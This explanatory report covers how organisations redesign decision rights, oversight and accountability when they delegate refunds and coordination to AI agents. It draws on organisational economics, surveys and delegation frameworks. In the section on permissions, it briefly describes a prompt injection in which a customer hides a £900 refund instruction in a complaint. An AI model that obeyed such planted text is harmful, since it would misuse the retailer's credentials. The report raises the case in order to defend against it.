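# Institutional redesign for delegating judgement and coordination to AI systems

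## What organisations hand over to AI systems

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as software, accounts or messages. Companies and public bodies first gave such systems narrow tasks, like answering a customer's routine question. Many now intend to give them work that used to need an employee's discretion or a manager's attention. That raises questions about who may decide, who checks the decisions, who is responsible for mistakes, and how people can object to decisions that go against them. Institutional redesign means changing the arrangements that govern these matters.

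An institution, in this sense, is a lasting set of rules and roles that determines who may do what within an organisation or across a society. A court is an institution, and so is a shop's refund policy together with the staff who apply it. Institutions assign decision rights, which are recognised powers to make particular kinds of decision. For example, a clerk may approve refunds up to £200, and only a supervisor may approve larger ones. Decision rights normally come with accountability, the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences.

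### Judgement, execution and coordination

Judgement means deciding what matters and which option to take when rules and data do not settle the question. Execution means carrying out a decision that someone has already made. Coordination means fitting together the work of several people or systems by dividing tasks, passing on information and settling conflicts. Most jobs mix these, so organisations seldom had a reason to separate them. A clerk who weighs up a claim, pays it and tells the warehouse to expect a parcel does all three. Once software can take over one of these without the others, organisations have to choose which to hand over.

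People seem able to make that choice when asked. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of what people want from AI agents at home and at work, participants gave separate answers about how much work an AI should do, how closely humans should stay involved, how much the AI should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. These are stated preferences, and an organisation under pressure to cut costs may not respect them. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a formal model with a related distinction, between the content of an AI recommendation and the authority it is given. On that view, the same output can be a suggestion in one firm and a binding decision in another, depending only on each firm's rules.

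### A refund desk in four stages

Take a hypothetical online retailer whose refund desk settles 10,000 claims a week. (All the figures for the desk are invented.)

At first the retailer's software only drafts replies. A clerk reads, corrects and sends each one, so decision rights stay the same on paper, but the clerks' attention shifts to checking drafts. In a 1971 essay quoted at length by Conversable Economist (2015), Herbert Simon argued that a new information system relieves the rest of the organisation only if it absorbs more information than it produces. If a clerk needs two minutes per draft, checking 10,000 drafts a week takes about 333 hours, or nine people working full time. The retailer saves staff time only if writing the replies used to take longer than that. Drafting systems can also affect who controls decisions. Economists distinguish formal authority, the official right to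 decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI, arguing that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even while managers keep the sign-off.

Next the retailer lets the software pay any refund claim under £50 that comes with a receipt and a scanned return label. This is execution, and it disrupts the desk's financial controls, meaning its access permissions, its spending limits and its ways of recovering money. Having a clerk make each payment had been one of those controls, whether or not anyone had written it down, because a clerk who saw the same address forty times in a morning would have stopped. Errors can also spread further than one careless clerk's mistakes, since a software fault affects every claim that fits the pattern. If a misread date field affects 3 per cent of claims,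 the desk pays 300 wrong refunds in the first week.

Organisations also hand over disputed claims, such as when a customer writes that a jacket arrived torn but the warehouse photograph shows it whole. No rule settles the matter, so whoever decides it exercises judgement. Handing this over directly affects decision rights and accountability, since somebody must now explain a refusal that no member of staff made. Rare situations are also concentrated among disputed claims, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute gives a statistical reason for extra care with them. Developers who train a model for good average performance accept worse performance in rare situations in exchange for better performance in common ones, and the model may give no signal when a situation is rare.

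A retailer that believes it has delegated only refund payments to an AI system may have delegated a good deal of judgement as well. When a refund rule uses vague phrases such as "reasonable wear" or "promptly returned", the system applying it has to decide which cases qualify.

In the last stage, the software assigns work. It sends hard claims to particular clerks, orders inspections from the warehouse system and books collections with a courier's own agent. This coordination disrupts management because it raises questions about who gives instructions, who knows how the week is going and who settles disputes between the warehouse and the finance department. Connecting the systems does not answer those questions. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes technical integration, which gives an agent access to the databases and channels it needs, from institutional integration,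 which gives agents a shared understanding of their roles and obligations. With only technical integration, the refund software can message the warehouse system even though nobody has decided whether the refund desk may overrule a warehouse inspection. Institutional integration is not enough either, because the software needs a channel to use the authority it has been given.

At each stage, the retailer can place human review, a person's check on an AI system's decision, before, during or after the action. In review before the action, a clerk approves every refund, so refunds go out only as fast as the clerk can work. In review during the action, a supervisor watches the payments go out and can halt them, which helps only if she notices trouble in time. In review afterwards, an auditor samples last week's payments. This is inexpensive and suits small refunds because the retailer can correct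 most of them. None of the three suits work assignment well, because a single assignment rarely looks wrong and the harm of a bad pattern (one clerk with all the angry customers, another who never learns the hard cases) may take months to show. It is also unclear how much one reviewer can attend to. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats this question as central to oversight.

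### Institutions designed around people

The retailer's difficulties are not peculiar to refunds. The classic accounts of how organisations work all describe arrangements that people made for other people.

The sociologist Max Weber described the modern office in *Bureaucracy* (1921). Rules fix each official's duties and limit each official's powers. Officials have training, apply general rules and keep written files, and a person who dislikes a lower office's decision can appeal to a higher one. Some of this suits software well, because a machine can follow general rules and keep records, and Weber's office already continues when an official leaves. Appeals suit software less well because their value comes from having a different decision-maker review the case. If a retailer runs the same model at both levels, the customer may meet the same error twice.

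In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon called organisations "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute". Nobody can survey every option and consequence, so organisations settle for good-enough choices, replace broad goals with measurable ones, and divide decisions among specialists, whose work they coordinate through communication and authority. Software that can read all 10,000 claims weakens one reason for dividing them among specialists, but the shortage of attention then shifts to the people who must check the software.

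Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. His answer in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) was that using the market has a cost, because someone must discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to obey directions within certain limits and the employer fills in the details later. Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), called the firm a "little planned society". A refund clerk's contract can stay vague because the clerk knows roughly what the job involves and can query or refuse an order that falls outside it. A retailer that hands refunds to software has no such agreement with it, so the retailer must set the limits itself, including many that it never needed to state before.

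### What agents do in late 2026

Organisations most often hand over software development and customer support. In *Agentic AI* (2026), the technology blogger Rod Trent describes coding agents that take a reported fault, set up an isolated copy of the system, change several files, run the tests and submit the result for approval. He attributes their success to fast feedback, since code either passes its tests or fails them, but he finds full autonomy rare. This is one commentator's view, but survey evidence is consistent with it. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026, and Inc. Russia reports that their firms were scaling up agents mainly in low-risk, repetitive work: customer support, IT and software development.

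Few organisations have gone as far as the last stage of the refund desk. Only 15 per cent of Deloitte's respondents had several agents working together at scale, while 43 per cent were expanding their use and 42 per cent were testing small numbers, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). In a similar Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries, 10 per cent let agents decide across several business functions without human approval, and 9 per cent used agents that could safely coordinate work between company applications, according to the Russian trade outlet Sostav.

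Leaders expect to hand over much more than they do now. In the Deloitte survey, 61 per cent expected agents to run most of their processes by 2030 with little or no human involvement, while 16 per cent considered their processes ready for that now. Inc. Russia reports that Cisco wants AI to write 70 per cent of its products in full by the end of 2027, though the company's president, Jeetu Patel, concedes that nobody has settled who is responsible for what an agent does. Some survey figures combine current practice with plans. In *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, Plumb (2026) counts firms that let agents change live software based on automated tests, without prior human review, together with firms preparing to do so within a year. The combined share fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August, and it gives only an upper limit on how many surveyed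 firms have dropped prior review. The 19-point fall in one month may also partly reflect changes in who answered.

What organisations can delegate also depends on what AI systems can do, which is changing. *Organizing Intelligence* (Gonzalez, 2026), a primer from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an instruction to diversify a firm's raw-material suppliers to cut its carbon footprint by a quarter at no extra cost. Gonzalez wrote in May 2026 that no agent available early that year could fully carry out this instruction. Models have improved since, so citations of this claim should include its date.

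### Adapt the old rules or write new ones

The main disagreement in the subject is whether existing management and law can be extended to cover all this. In 2025 MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) asked a panel of academics and practitioners whether they agreed with the statement "Holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69 per cent agreed or strongly agreed and 25 per cent disagreed.

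The majority mostly cited AI's autonomy, speed and opacity. Jai Ganesh of Harman International said that managers' existing systems suit machines that behave predictably, and that an agent needs a defined role, with permitted decisions and thresholds for passing a case to a human. Much of this stays implicit with human staff. Shelley McKinley of GitHub said that firms did not build their current workflows for the speed and scale of AI, and must redesign them so that people can trace a decision or step in. Yan Chow of Automation Anywhere added that causation and fault are hard to prove in an opaque system, and that nobody can sue or imprison the system itself.

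The dissenters replied that managers have always delegated to people whose thinking they cannot see. Ben Dias of the airline group IAG argued that managers already stay accountable for unpredictable team members by setting boundaries, watching outcomes and monitoring where necessary, and that an AI agent is one more team member. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai suspected that the call for new management models often serves to avoid naming a responsible human.

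The vote makes the two sides look further apart than they are. Some of those who disagreed were rejecting the premise that software could be accountable at all. Steven Vosloo of UNICEF said that it cannot be, and that the people who make and deploy it are. Someone who holds that view could still want new approval limits for a refund system. McKinley, on the other side, also held the people who build and use agents accountable. The panel was a chosen group of experts answering a question about management, so the percentages are little evidence of whether the law needs to change.

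The two sides still disagree about whether a named person, using familiar tools, could know enough and act soon enough for naming them to serve a purpose. Dias is probably right about the refund desk's payments, because existing spending limits and audits also work on software. His analogy is weaker for disputed claims and for assigning work. A manager who corrects a clerk relies on the clerk to remember the correction, care about her job and ask when she is unsure, and a retailer cannot assume any of this of software. Shah's comparisons also only partly support his case. He named nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading as fast, complex and opaque systems that people already govern, but governments regulate all three through specialised rules and agencies, which is close to what the other side is asking for.

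Outside the panel, the Knight Institute essay makes the best case for continuity. It treats AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, reorganises relations among people by reducing a complicated world to manageable summaries. This is a reason not to expect a clean break, but it doesn't show that present rules suffice, and the essay also predicts that AI will worsen some old problems of organisation and create new ones. Gonzalez expects far more change. He says AI "will rewrite the core assumptions" of how people build and lead organisations, but he offers this as a personal conviction, and he works for a company that sells AI.

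*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) makes the most specific argument for new institutions. Human institutions rely on lasting identities and reputations, since people keep promises partly because others will remember. An operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent overnight, and a sanction against the old version then has no effect. Törnberg concludes that accountability must rest on identifiable human or organisational operators, with records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Shah's slogan also demands a name but leaves out the record-keeping. Törnberg does not claim to know that his proposed institutions would work, and suggests testing them in experiments with matched populations of agents working under different rules.

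## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Naming someone to answer for an AI system's decisions does not tell a firm which decisions the system should make. The simplest way to choose is to compare expected costs. Let c be the cost of making one decision, e the share of decisions that turn out wrong, and L the loss from a wrong one, with the letter a for the AI system and h for a human. If nobody reviews the AI's decisions, the firm saves money by handing a decision over whenever

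c_a + e_a·L < c_h + e_h·L

### Small claims and large ones

Suppose that at the refund desk a clerk's decision costs £4 and is wrong 3 per cent of the time, while the software's decision costs £1.20 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time. The software saves £2.80 per claim but adds two percentage points of error, so it breaks even when a mistake costs £140 (£2.80 ÷ 0.02). Claims where a mistake would cost less than that go to the software, and larger ones stay with clerks. For example, if a mistake would cost £40, the expected cost per claim is £3.20 with the software and £5.20 with a clerk. If it would cost £400, the expected cost is £21.20 with the software and £16 with a clerk.

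L, the loss from a wrong decision, can be larger than the refund. A retailer that pays a false £40 claim loses about £40, but one that wrongly refuses an honest customer may lose her future orders. If those orders are worth £200, a clerk should decide even a £40 claim when the likely mistake is a wrongful refusal.

Small changes in the software's error rate also move the threshold a long way. At 4 per cent the break-even loss doubles to £280, and at 6 per cent it falls to about £93. A retailer that checked 1,000 past claims and found 50 mistakes could not confidently rule out an error rate of either 4 or 6 per cent. If the software matched the clerks' 3 per cent, it would handle every claim under this rule, whatever the stakes.

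When people check the software's work, their time belongs in c_a. One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, a blog post on delegation, calculates the time saved on a seven-hour task. With a 72 per cent chance of success and an hour spent evaluating each attempt, the delegator still saves about three hours on average.

### What the averages hide

The rule multiplies an error rate by a loss, so it gives the same result whether mistakes are scattered or arrive together. Say the software settles 8,000 small claims a week. If it gets 5 per cent wrong and the mistakes are unrelated, it makes 400 mistakes in an average week and perhaps 440 in a bad one. If it is normally perfect but has a fault that spoils every decision in one week out of twenty, the average is still 400, but the bad week brings 8,000. A retailer that could absorb the first pattern might not survive the second, so it has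 reason to cap what the software can pay out in a day even when the rule favours handing over the decisions.

Averages also hide who bears the mistakes. An overall error rate of 5 per cent could mean 3 per cent for five customers in six and 15 per cent for the rest, who might be those whose receipts are in another language. The rule treats that as no worse than 5 per cent for everyone. A retailer that objects has to add its own limit, such as a maximum error rate for each group of customers, and accept that meeting it may cost more.

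The rule also treats the human error rate as fixed. But how often a clerk gets a claim wrong depends partly on how hard she looks, which may depend on whether the decision is hers. Economists have a theory of how authority affects effort, developed for human superiors and subordinates and later adapted to AI.

### Keeping the title and losing the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) traces the gap between formal and real authority to information. In its model, a superior employs a subordinate to find a worthwhile project, and either can learn what the projects are worth, but only by spending effort. If the superior has learned the values, she picks the project she likes best. If she hasn't, she in effect leaves the decision to the subordinate by approving whatever the subordinate proposes, provided that their interests are not too far apart, because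 a blind choice of her own could turn out much worse.

A manager who always accepts a system's advice because she has no time to examine it has only formal authority. She can say no but never has grounds to do so. The acceptance rate alone does not prove this, since a manager who examines each recommendation and agrees with it still has real authority. The test is whether she would recognise a bad recommendation. Aghion and Tirole single out overload as a cause, writing that a superior responsible for too many activities "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects".

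In some versions of the model, even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out the loss-making options. A refund supervisor who cannot study every claim could likewise refuse to release money without the courier's scan of the returned parcel. The software's own explanation of its decision would not be enough, because she cannot verify it.

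Superiors give formal authority to subordinates mainly to encourage initiative, since a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. People also value control over matters that affect them, and may take a job on worse terms to get it. Neither reason applies to software, which does not perform worse when its operator overrules it and has no wages to give up in exchange for control. The case for giving software the final say therefore has to rest on cost, speed or accuracy.

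Changing a technical setting can also shift authority. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) discusses Jev, a model that TypeSafe AI sells for making quick, structured decisions inside other software. Users can set a confidence threshold above which the software acts and below which it passes the case on. If a refund desk lowers that threshold from 90 to 80 per cent, the software takes over the cases in between, which clerks used to decide. Whoever maintains the setting has then moved authority without changing the organisation chart. Hill concludes that a threshold allocates practical decision rights, so a firm should decide who may alter it as deliberately as it decides who may approve a large refund.

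### When the human should decide even though the AI chooses better

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted this theory to a choice between a human and an AI system. The model has an organisation, a human agent, an AI and several possible projects. At the start, nobody knows which project is which. The organisation's favourite project is worth B to the organisation and βb to the human. The human's favourite is worth b to the human and αB to the organisation. Both α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two parties' interests agree. The other projects are bad enough that nobody would pick a project at random, and doing nothing is worth zero.

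Events run in four steps:

1. The organisation gives the final decision to the human or to the AI.
2. The human chooses how much effort to spend. Effort brings a probability p of learning what the projects are worth (the paper writes e) at a personal cost g(p), which rises ever more steeply.
3. Whichever party lacks the final decision reports what it has found, in a form that the other can verify. The AI finds the payoffs with probability q (E in the paper), at no extra cost.
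4. The party with authority picks a project.

The AI, when it finds anything, picks the organisation's favourite. The human picks her own. That gives these expected payoffs:

| Who decides | Organisation receives | Human receives |
|---|---|---|
| Human | p·αB + (1−p)·qB | p·b + (1−p)·qβb − g(p) |
| AI | qB + (1−q)·p·αB | qβb + (1−q)·p·b − g(p) |

The human increases her effort until the burden of a little more equals its benefit. When she decides, the gain from extra effort is (1−qβ)b, because success replaces the AI's choice with her own. When the AI decides, the gain is only (1−q)b, because her findings matter only if the AI has found nothing. The first gain is at least as large, so she works at least as hard when she has authority. Athey and colleagues describe the danger of giving the AI authority as people falling "asleep at the wheel".

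Write p_H for her effort when she decides and p_AI for her effort when the AI does. Comparing the organisation's payoffs, the human should keep authority when

p_H·(α − q) > p_AI·α(1 − q)

If q is at least α, the left side is zero or negative, and the AI should decide no matter how hard the human would have worked. Otherwise, the answer depends on how much harder the human works when given authority.

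With α = 0.9, β = 0.5, q = 0.4, b = 1 and an effort cost of p²/2 (a form the paper also uses), the human finds an answer with probability 0.8 if she decides and 0.6 if the AI does. The organisation expects 0.80B under human authority and 0.724B under AI authority. It should therefore leave the decision with her because she works harder when she decides, even though the AI's choice would be worth more to it whenever both had found an answer. If she had worked at the 0.6 level regardless, human authority would have brought only 0.70B and the AI should have decided.

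By the same arithmetic, a worse AI can be more profitable. If the human stays in charge and q falls from 0.4 to 0.2, she can rely less on the AI as a backup, so her probability of finding an answer rises to 0.9 and the organisation's return rises from 0.80B to 0.83B. But if her own stake b is 0.8 instead of 1, the same cut lowers the return from 0.72B to about 0.70B. Athey and colleagues show that a better AI always raises the organisation's return if the human's interests are far enough from the organisation's, or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

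They sort the possibilities into four types:

| Type of AI | Who decides | When the model favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI | The AI is nearly perfect and unbiased |
| Augmentation | Human | The AI is fairly weak, interests are close, and effort responds little to the AI's quality |
| Unreliable | AI | The AI is fairly strong and interests diverge, but effort still matters and responds strongly, so the organisation stops short of the best AI it could build |
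| Antagonistic | Human | The AI is fairly weak and interests are close, but effort responds strongly, so the organisation accepts an AI whose choices the human dislikes |

Athey's example of the antagonistic type, given to Miller (2020) for Stanford's business school, also shows its weakness. Some hiring managers prefer people who look like themselves. An AI trained on their past choices would copy that preference and keep them content. An unbiased AI would irritate them into reading every application, but they would read in order to argue for the candidates they already favoured. The organisation would get the effort it wanted, but the bias would remain. If it let the AI overrule the managers instead, its choices may become fairer, but the managers may stop trying.

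The model is purely theoretical and includes no data. It also leaves out pay and job design, though an employer would normally try a bonus for catching mistakes before buying worse software. A more serious limitation for current systems is that the AI in the basic model either finds the right answer or reports nothing. The Knight Institute essay warned of systems that give a confident wrong answer in rare cases. With such a system, the human needs to be alert exactly when the AI appears to have succeeded.

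Its lesson for the break-even rule is more convincing than its advice about building worse AI. Suppose the refund software takes the 8,000 small claims, each with £40 at stake, and saves £2 on every one, or £16,000 a week. Clerks keep the 2,000 large claims, each with £400 at stake. If the clerks become less careful and their error rate rises from 3 to 4 per cent, the retailer loses £8,000 a week, half the saving, on claims it never handed over. Comparing error rates from before the change would not have revealed this loss.

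### Whether judgement is still the scarce part

The break-even rule needs a value for L. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) uses "judgement" to mean the work of finding such a value, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. In the paper's account, a decision combines a prediction about the state of the world with knowledge of what each action would be worth in each state. Machine learning makes the prediction easy to obtain, but determining those payoffs takes a lot of work.

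Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a £500 purchase a 10 per cent chance of being fraudulent. The expected loss from approving it is £50. If turning away an honest customer costs the bank £20 in goodwill, the expected loss from refusing is £18, so the bank should refuse. If it costs £100, the expected loss from refusing is £90, so the bank should approve. A more accurate fraud model would not help the bank work out which goodwill figure is right. Cheaper prediction therefore makes judgement more valuable, at least while judgement is not too difficult, though the people who now supply it may not be the ones who benefit. Agrawal and colleagues ask, for example, whether radiologists would still be best placed to weigh up a biopsy once machines read scans.

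The argument rests on the assumption that only humans can work out payoffs. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) argues that this assumption no longer holds. Models now rank job applicants, write peer reviews and certify compliance reports, and each of these outputs looks like a judgement and costs almost nothing to produce. On this view, checked information, records of where a claim came from, and legitimacy (the social authority that makes people accept a decision as binding) become scarce instead. The paper adds "integration capacity", the amount of delegated AI judgement that a community will tolerate before it stops trusting the institution that issues it.

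A month later he made the claim more precise. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, he wrote that what AI produces easily is a counterfeit of judgement. It predicts what a competent judge would conclude, but lacks the checking that would make the prediction trustworthy. He also conceded that the older view holds for narrow predictive systems in routine work.

The older assumption that machines cannot propose payoffs is out of date. A current language model can estimate what it costs a bank to turn away an honest customer and give reasons for its figure. But the right figure depends partly on what the bank is trying to achieve, and a plausible estimate does not settle whether its owners would rather lose customers or absorb fraud. Part of the older view therefore still holds, because someone with the authority to make that choice must make it.

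Lovén's case also has weaknesses. Both papers are opinion pieces without new data, and the figures in the second come from science, where success is unusually hard to check. It cites an estimate that machines had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of reviews at recent AI conferences, but this measures how common the practice is, not the quality of the reviews. It also cites a check of one journal issue in which only one in fourteen articles with an open-data badge fully reproduced. That is a striking failure of certification, but it does not show that AI caused it. Lovén knows of nobody who systematically measures integration capacity. "Counterfeit" is also the wrong word where outcomes soon show whether a decision was right. For example, a bank that learns which payments its customers later dispute can score its model's decisions directly.

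Hill offers a way to reconcile the two sides by separating four tasks that both tend to treat as one: predicting, scoring something against a criterion, deciding which criteria matter and authorising action. Making one of these easier need not make the others easier. There is some evidence that scoring has become easier. Hill reports a 2026 comparison by Addis and colleagues in which repeated ChatGPT ratings of creative work were about as consistent with one another as expert ratings, although consistency does not show that ratings are correct. The ChatGPT ratings also differed systematically from the expert ratings in level and spread.

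Collecting more ratings does not solve this. In another study that Hill describes, Kohli (2026) had nine leading language models from seven families judge whether one statement follows from another. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, the nine together supplied about as much information as two independent voters. That ratio is specific to those tests and models, but the problem is general. If nine models examine the same warehouse photograph of a torn jacket, they all lack whatever information it leaves out, and one call to the courier may add more than all of them.

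So the dispute is largely about verifiability, meaning how easily and reliably one can tell whether a task was done well. For routine refunds, the retailer can audit a sample, estimate e_a and L from the outcomes, and treat the software as an inexpensive predictor, as Agrawal and colleagues would. Disputed claims are closer to Lovén's description. The software can produce a well-argued refusal for every one of them, and a second model can rate the argument highly, without anyone finding out whether the jacket was torn. Until the retailer has an independent way to find out, it has no error rate to put into the rule, and it should be reluctant to let the software make the final decision.

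### How far evidence changes willingness to delegate

A firm may decline to act on good evidence about an AI system's accuracy. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning tested this in *Delegating to AI* (2026), a Harvard Business School working paper based on a survey of 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. The start-ups had 16 employees on average, and 66 per cent offered a product or service that included generative AI, so the founders were unusually well disposed to the technology.

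The founders first estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled human. They then gave the probability that they would delegate this work to a human alone, to a human working with AI, and to AI alone. Colaiacovo and Koning randomly assigned each founder to see either optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance in customer service, then again measured the founders' beliefs and willingness to delegate.

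Founders who saw the optimistic information estimated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than those who saw the pessimistic version, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone was about 4 points higher. But the revised beliefs explained only a minority of the differences in willingness. Founders who agreed that AI matched a skilled human on about half of inquiries still disagreed sharply about whether to let it work alone. Across the sample, the average probability of delegating was 74.2 per cent for a human working with AI, 42.2 per cent for a human alone and 39.3 per cent for AI alone.

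Under the break-even rule, founders who agree about e_a may still differ over the loss L, because insulting a customer could lose one firm a sale and another its reputation. They may also be considering things the rule omits, or may dislike giving up control. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and it recorded what founders said about a hypothetical choice shortly after reading the information. Still, its results are evidence against expecting firms to hand work over as soon as a model passes some level of accuracy. A founder who wants to know whether her reluctance is prudent could start by writing down the loss she has in mind and comparing it with the break-even figure.

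## Setting the terms of a delegated task

Once a retailer has chosen which claims its software should settle, it has to set the terms on which the software works. Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in February 2026, divides a handover into steps: describing the task, splitting it, choosing who does it, granting permissions, agreeing on monitoring, verifying the result and reassigning the work if it fails. The framework is a proposal that combines ideas from management research and computer security, and the paper reports no experiments.

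### Drafting a reply and sending a payment

The framework describes a task by its complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource needs, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much sensitive background the work requires) and subjectivity. Four of these do most to set the terms: verifiability, criticality (how serious the consequences are if the task goes wrong), reversibility (how far anyone can undo the effects) and subjectivity (how far success depends on preference). Two tasks at the refund desk differ on all four:

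| | Drafting a reply | Sending a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low while a clerk decides what goes out | Higher, because money leaves the firm |
| Verifiability | Facts are easy to check, but tone and helpfulness need a reader | Software can match the amount, order and card against records |
| Reversibility | Complete until someone sends it | Partial, because the retailer must recover the money |
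| Subjectivity | High | Low if a receipt and a return scan settle the claim |
| Suitable terms | Freedom over wording, no power to send | Fixed rules, a spending limit, checks before release |

A retailer that uses AI software to write drafts and pay customers needs to set stricter terms for the payments, even though they are easier to check. A clerk can delete a draft they dislike, so the retailer loses little by letting the software word it freely. But by the time an auditor finds a wrong payment, the customer may have spent the money. The retailer therefore has to check payments before making them, and a simple program can run most of the checks.

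An AI system that only drafts messages can, in effect, commit a retailer's money. If each draft appears beside a "send" button and a clerk has 300 to clear, the clerk may approve a promise of £45 with hardly a glance. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, argues that organisations often give software authority in this way, through screen layouts and default settings, without anyone deciding to. He proposes a "delegation contract", an internal record of what an agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, when it must stop, who answers for it and when managers must review the arrangement.

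Holmström illustrates this with a billing-support desk where software can have three levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the software drafts replies and a human sends them. At the next, it sends a standard reply about an invoice's status only if the ledger entry matches, the policy text is approved and the case shows no warning sign, such as a mention of hardship or fraud. At the highest, it closes a narrow class of routine cases without prior approval, but it cannot waive a charge. Each move to a higher level requires a new decision by a senior manager, however well the software did at the level below. Holmström does not measure whether such contracts reduce mistakes.

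### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

The framework's strictest rule is "contract-first decomposition", which lets a delegator hand over a task only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part can be verified by an available method, such as an automated test.

Suppose settling a claim takes ten steps, and the software gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole claim right only 82 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁰). If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and a clerk corrects them, the figure rises to 98 per cent. A single check of the finished claim would do just as well if it also caught nine faulty claims in ten, so splitting the task into steps helps only when the steps are easier to check than the finished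 claim.

The parts of a task are often easier to check than the whole, since matching a parcel scan to an order is easier than assessing a customer's story. The splitting rule fails when the value of the work lies in how the parts fit together. A reply to an angry customer can give the correct order number, amount and policy and still not answer her question. *DelegateEval* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which adopts the same splitting rule, gives similar examples from professional services, such as a report full of charts that rests on an unsuitable analysis and a complete mathematical solution that the student doesn't understand. Splitting such work further adds checks on the parts without checking whether the client got what they wanted.

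*Intelligent AI Delegation* partly concedes this. It says that hard-to-verify tasks need either a highly trusted agent or expensive supervision, and that highly subjective ones need a person to specify what she wants and give repeated feedback. It adds that people may disagree about the result even when they have a detailed marking scheme. These points are hard to reconcile with making precise verification a binding condition for delegation. Taken literally, that rule would prevent a retailer from giving the software any part of a torn-jacket dispute. The retailer could more sensibly delegate the questions it can check, such as whether the courier scanned the parcel, and leave a person to decide the dispute as a whole.

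### From assignment to acceptance

To choose who does each part, the delegator weighs cost, speed, quality and privacy. In the framework, agents and people would bid for tasks in open markets, and some work would go to people partly to preserve their skills. A refund desk has fewer options, perhaps its own software, a clerk and a courier's agent. Success at a similar task is weak evidence that any of them will do this one well. Software that writes excellent refund letters, for example, may still be poor at deciding refunds. Holmström cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which GPT-4, by now an old model, made management consultants faster and better at some tasks but less accurate at a managerial task beyond the model's abilities.

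The task's properties then determine the permissions. For routine, reversible work the framework allows standing access, so the drafting software could always read order records. For high-stakes work it grants access only for the length of the task, sometimes after a human approves. For a payment, this might be permission to send £45 to the original card within the next ten minutes. Limits like these protect against what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing valid credentials. If a customer hides an instruction to refund £900 to another card in the text of a complaint, and the software follows it, the software would pass an identity check, but the limits on amount and card would still block the payment.

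Before the work starts, the parties also agree on how it will be monitored. Checking only the results takes little effort and suits drafts, which a clerk reads anyway. Payments justify a running log and an alert when the day's total looks unusual. A delegator may also ask to see a model's written reasoning, but it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

The framework gives four ways to verify a result. The delegator can inspect it, pay a third party to inspect it, demand a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly, or reward several agents for reaching the majority answer. At the refund desk, a proof could show that the refund program ran as written on the photograph, but not that the jacket was torn. Majority answers are weak evidence if the agents tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine language models did.

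If a check fails, a deadline passes or an agent stops responding, the delegator may reassign the task. How it does so depends on whether the task can be undone. Another model can rewrite a failed draft. But if the connection drops during a payment, the desk may not know whether the money has left, and a second agent could repeat a payment that already went through. For irreversible, critical tasks, the framework therefore requires the work to stop or go to a human. It also suggests waiting periods so that a task is not repeatedly passed between barely qualified agents.

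These formalities cost money, so the framework sets a "complexity floor" below which a delegator should skip them. Suppose the formalities cost 60p per task and cut the chance of a mistake from 5 to 2 per cent. They pay for themselves only when a mistake would cost more than £20 (£0.60 ÷ 0.03), so they aren't worthwhile for looking up a tracking number. Writing the terms once for a whole class of tasks lowers the floor. A contract that costs £5,000 to prepare and covers 8,000 claims a week adds about a penny per claim over a year. Holmström's standing contracts have this advantage over terms negotiated task by task. He too would exempt casual drafting and brainstorming that carry no organisational authority. Any exemption for small payments still needs a cap on their total, because a fraudster who learns the threshold can file a hundred claims just below it.

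### When one agent delegates to another

Suppose that the refund agent asks a logistics agent to arrange an inspection, and the logistics agent asks a courier's agent to collect the parcel. The framework requires each agent to pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. If P is the set of actions open to each agent, then

P_courier ⊆ P_logistics ⊆ P_refund

The courier's agent receives an address and a time slot but no access to payments, so an intruder who takes it over cannot issue refunds.

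A spending limit on each agent does not cap the total. If the refund agent may spend £50 and gives ten other agents a £50 limit each, none of them has more authority than the refund agent, but together they can spend £500. The retailer needs one shared budget that every payment reduces. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) defines several other restrictions on the delegation chain in a form that access-control software could evaluate: a delegation may cover only certain records, hold only under stated conditions, expire at a set time, pass down only a fixed number of links, or require approval from several parties.

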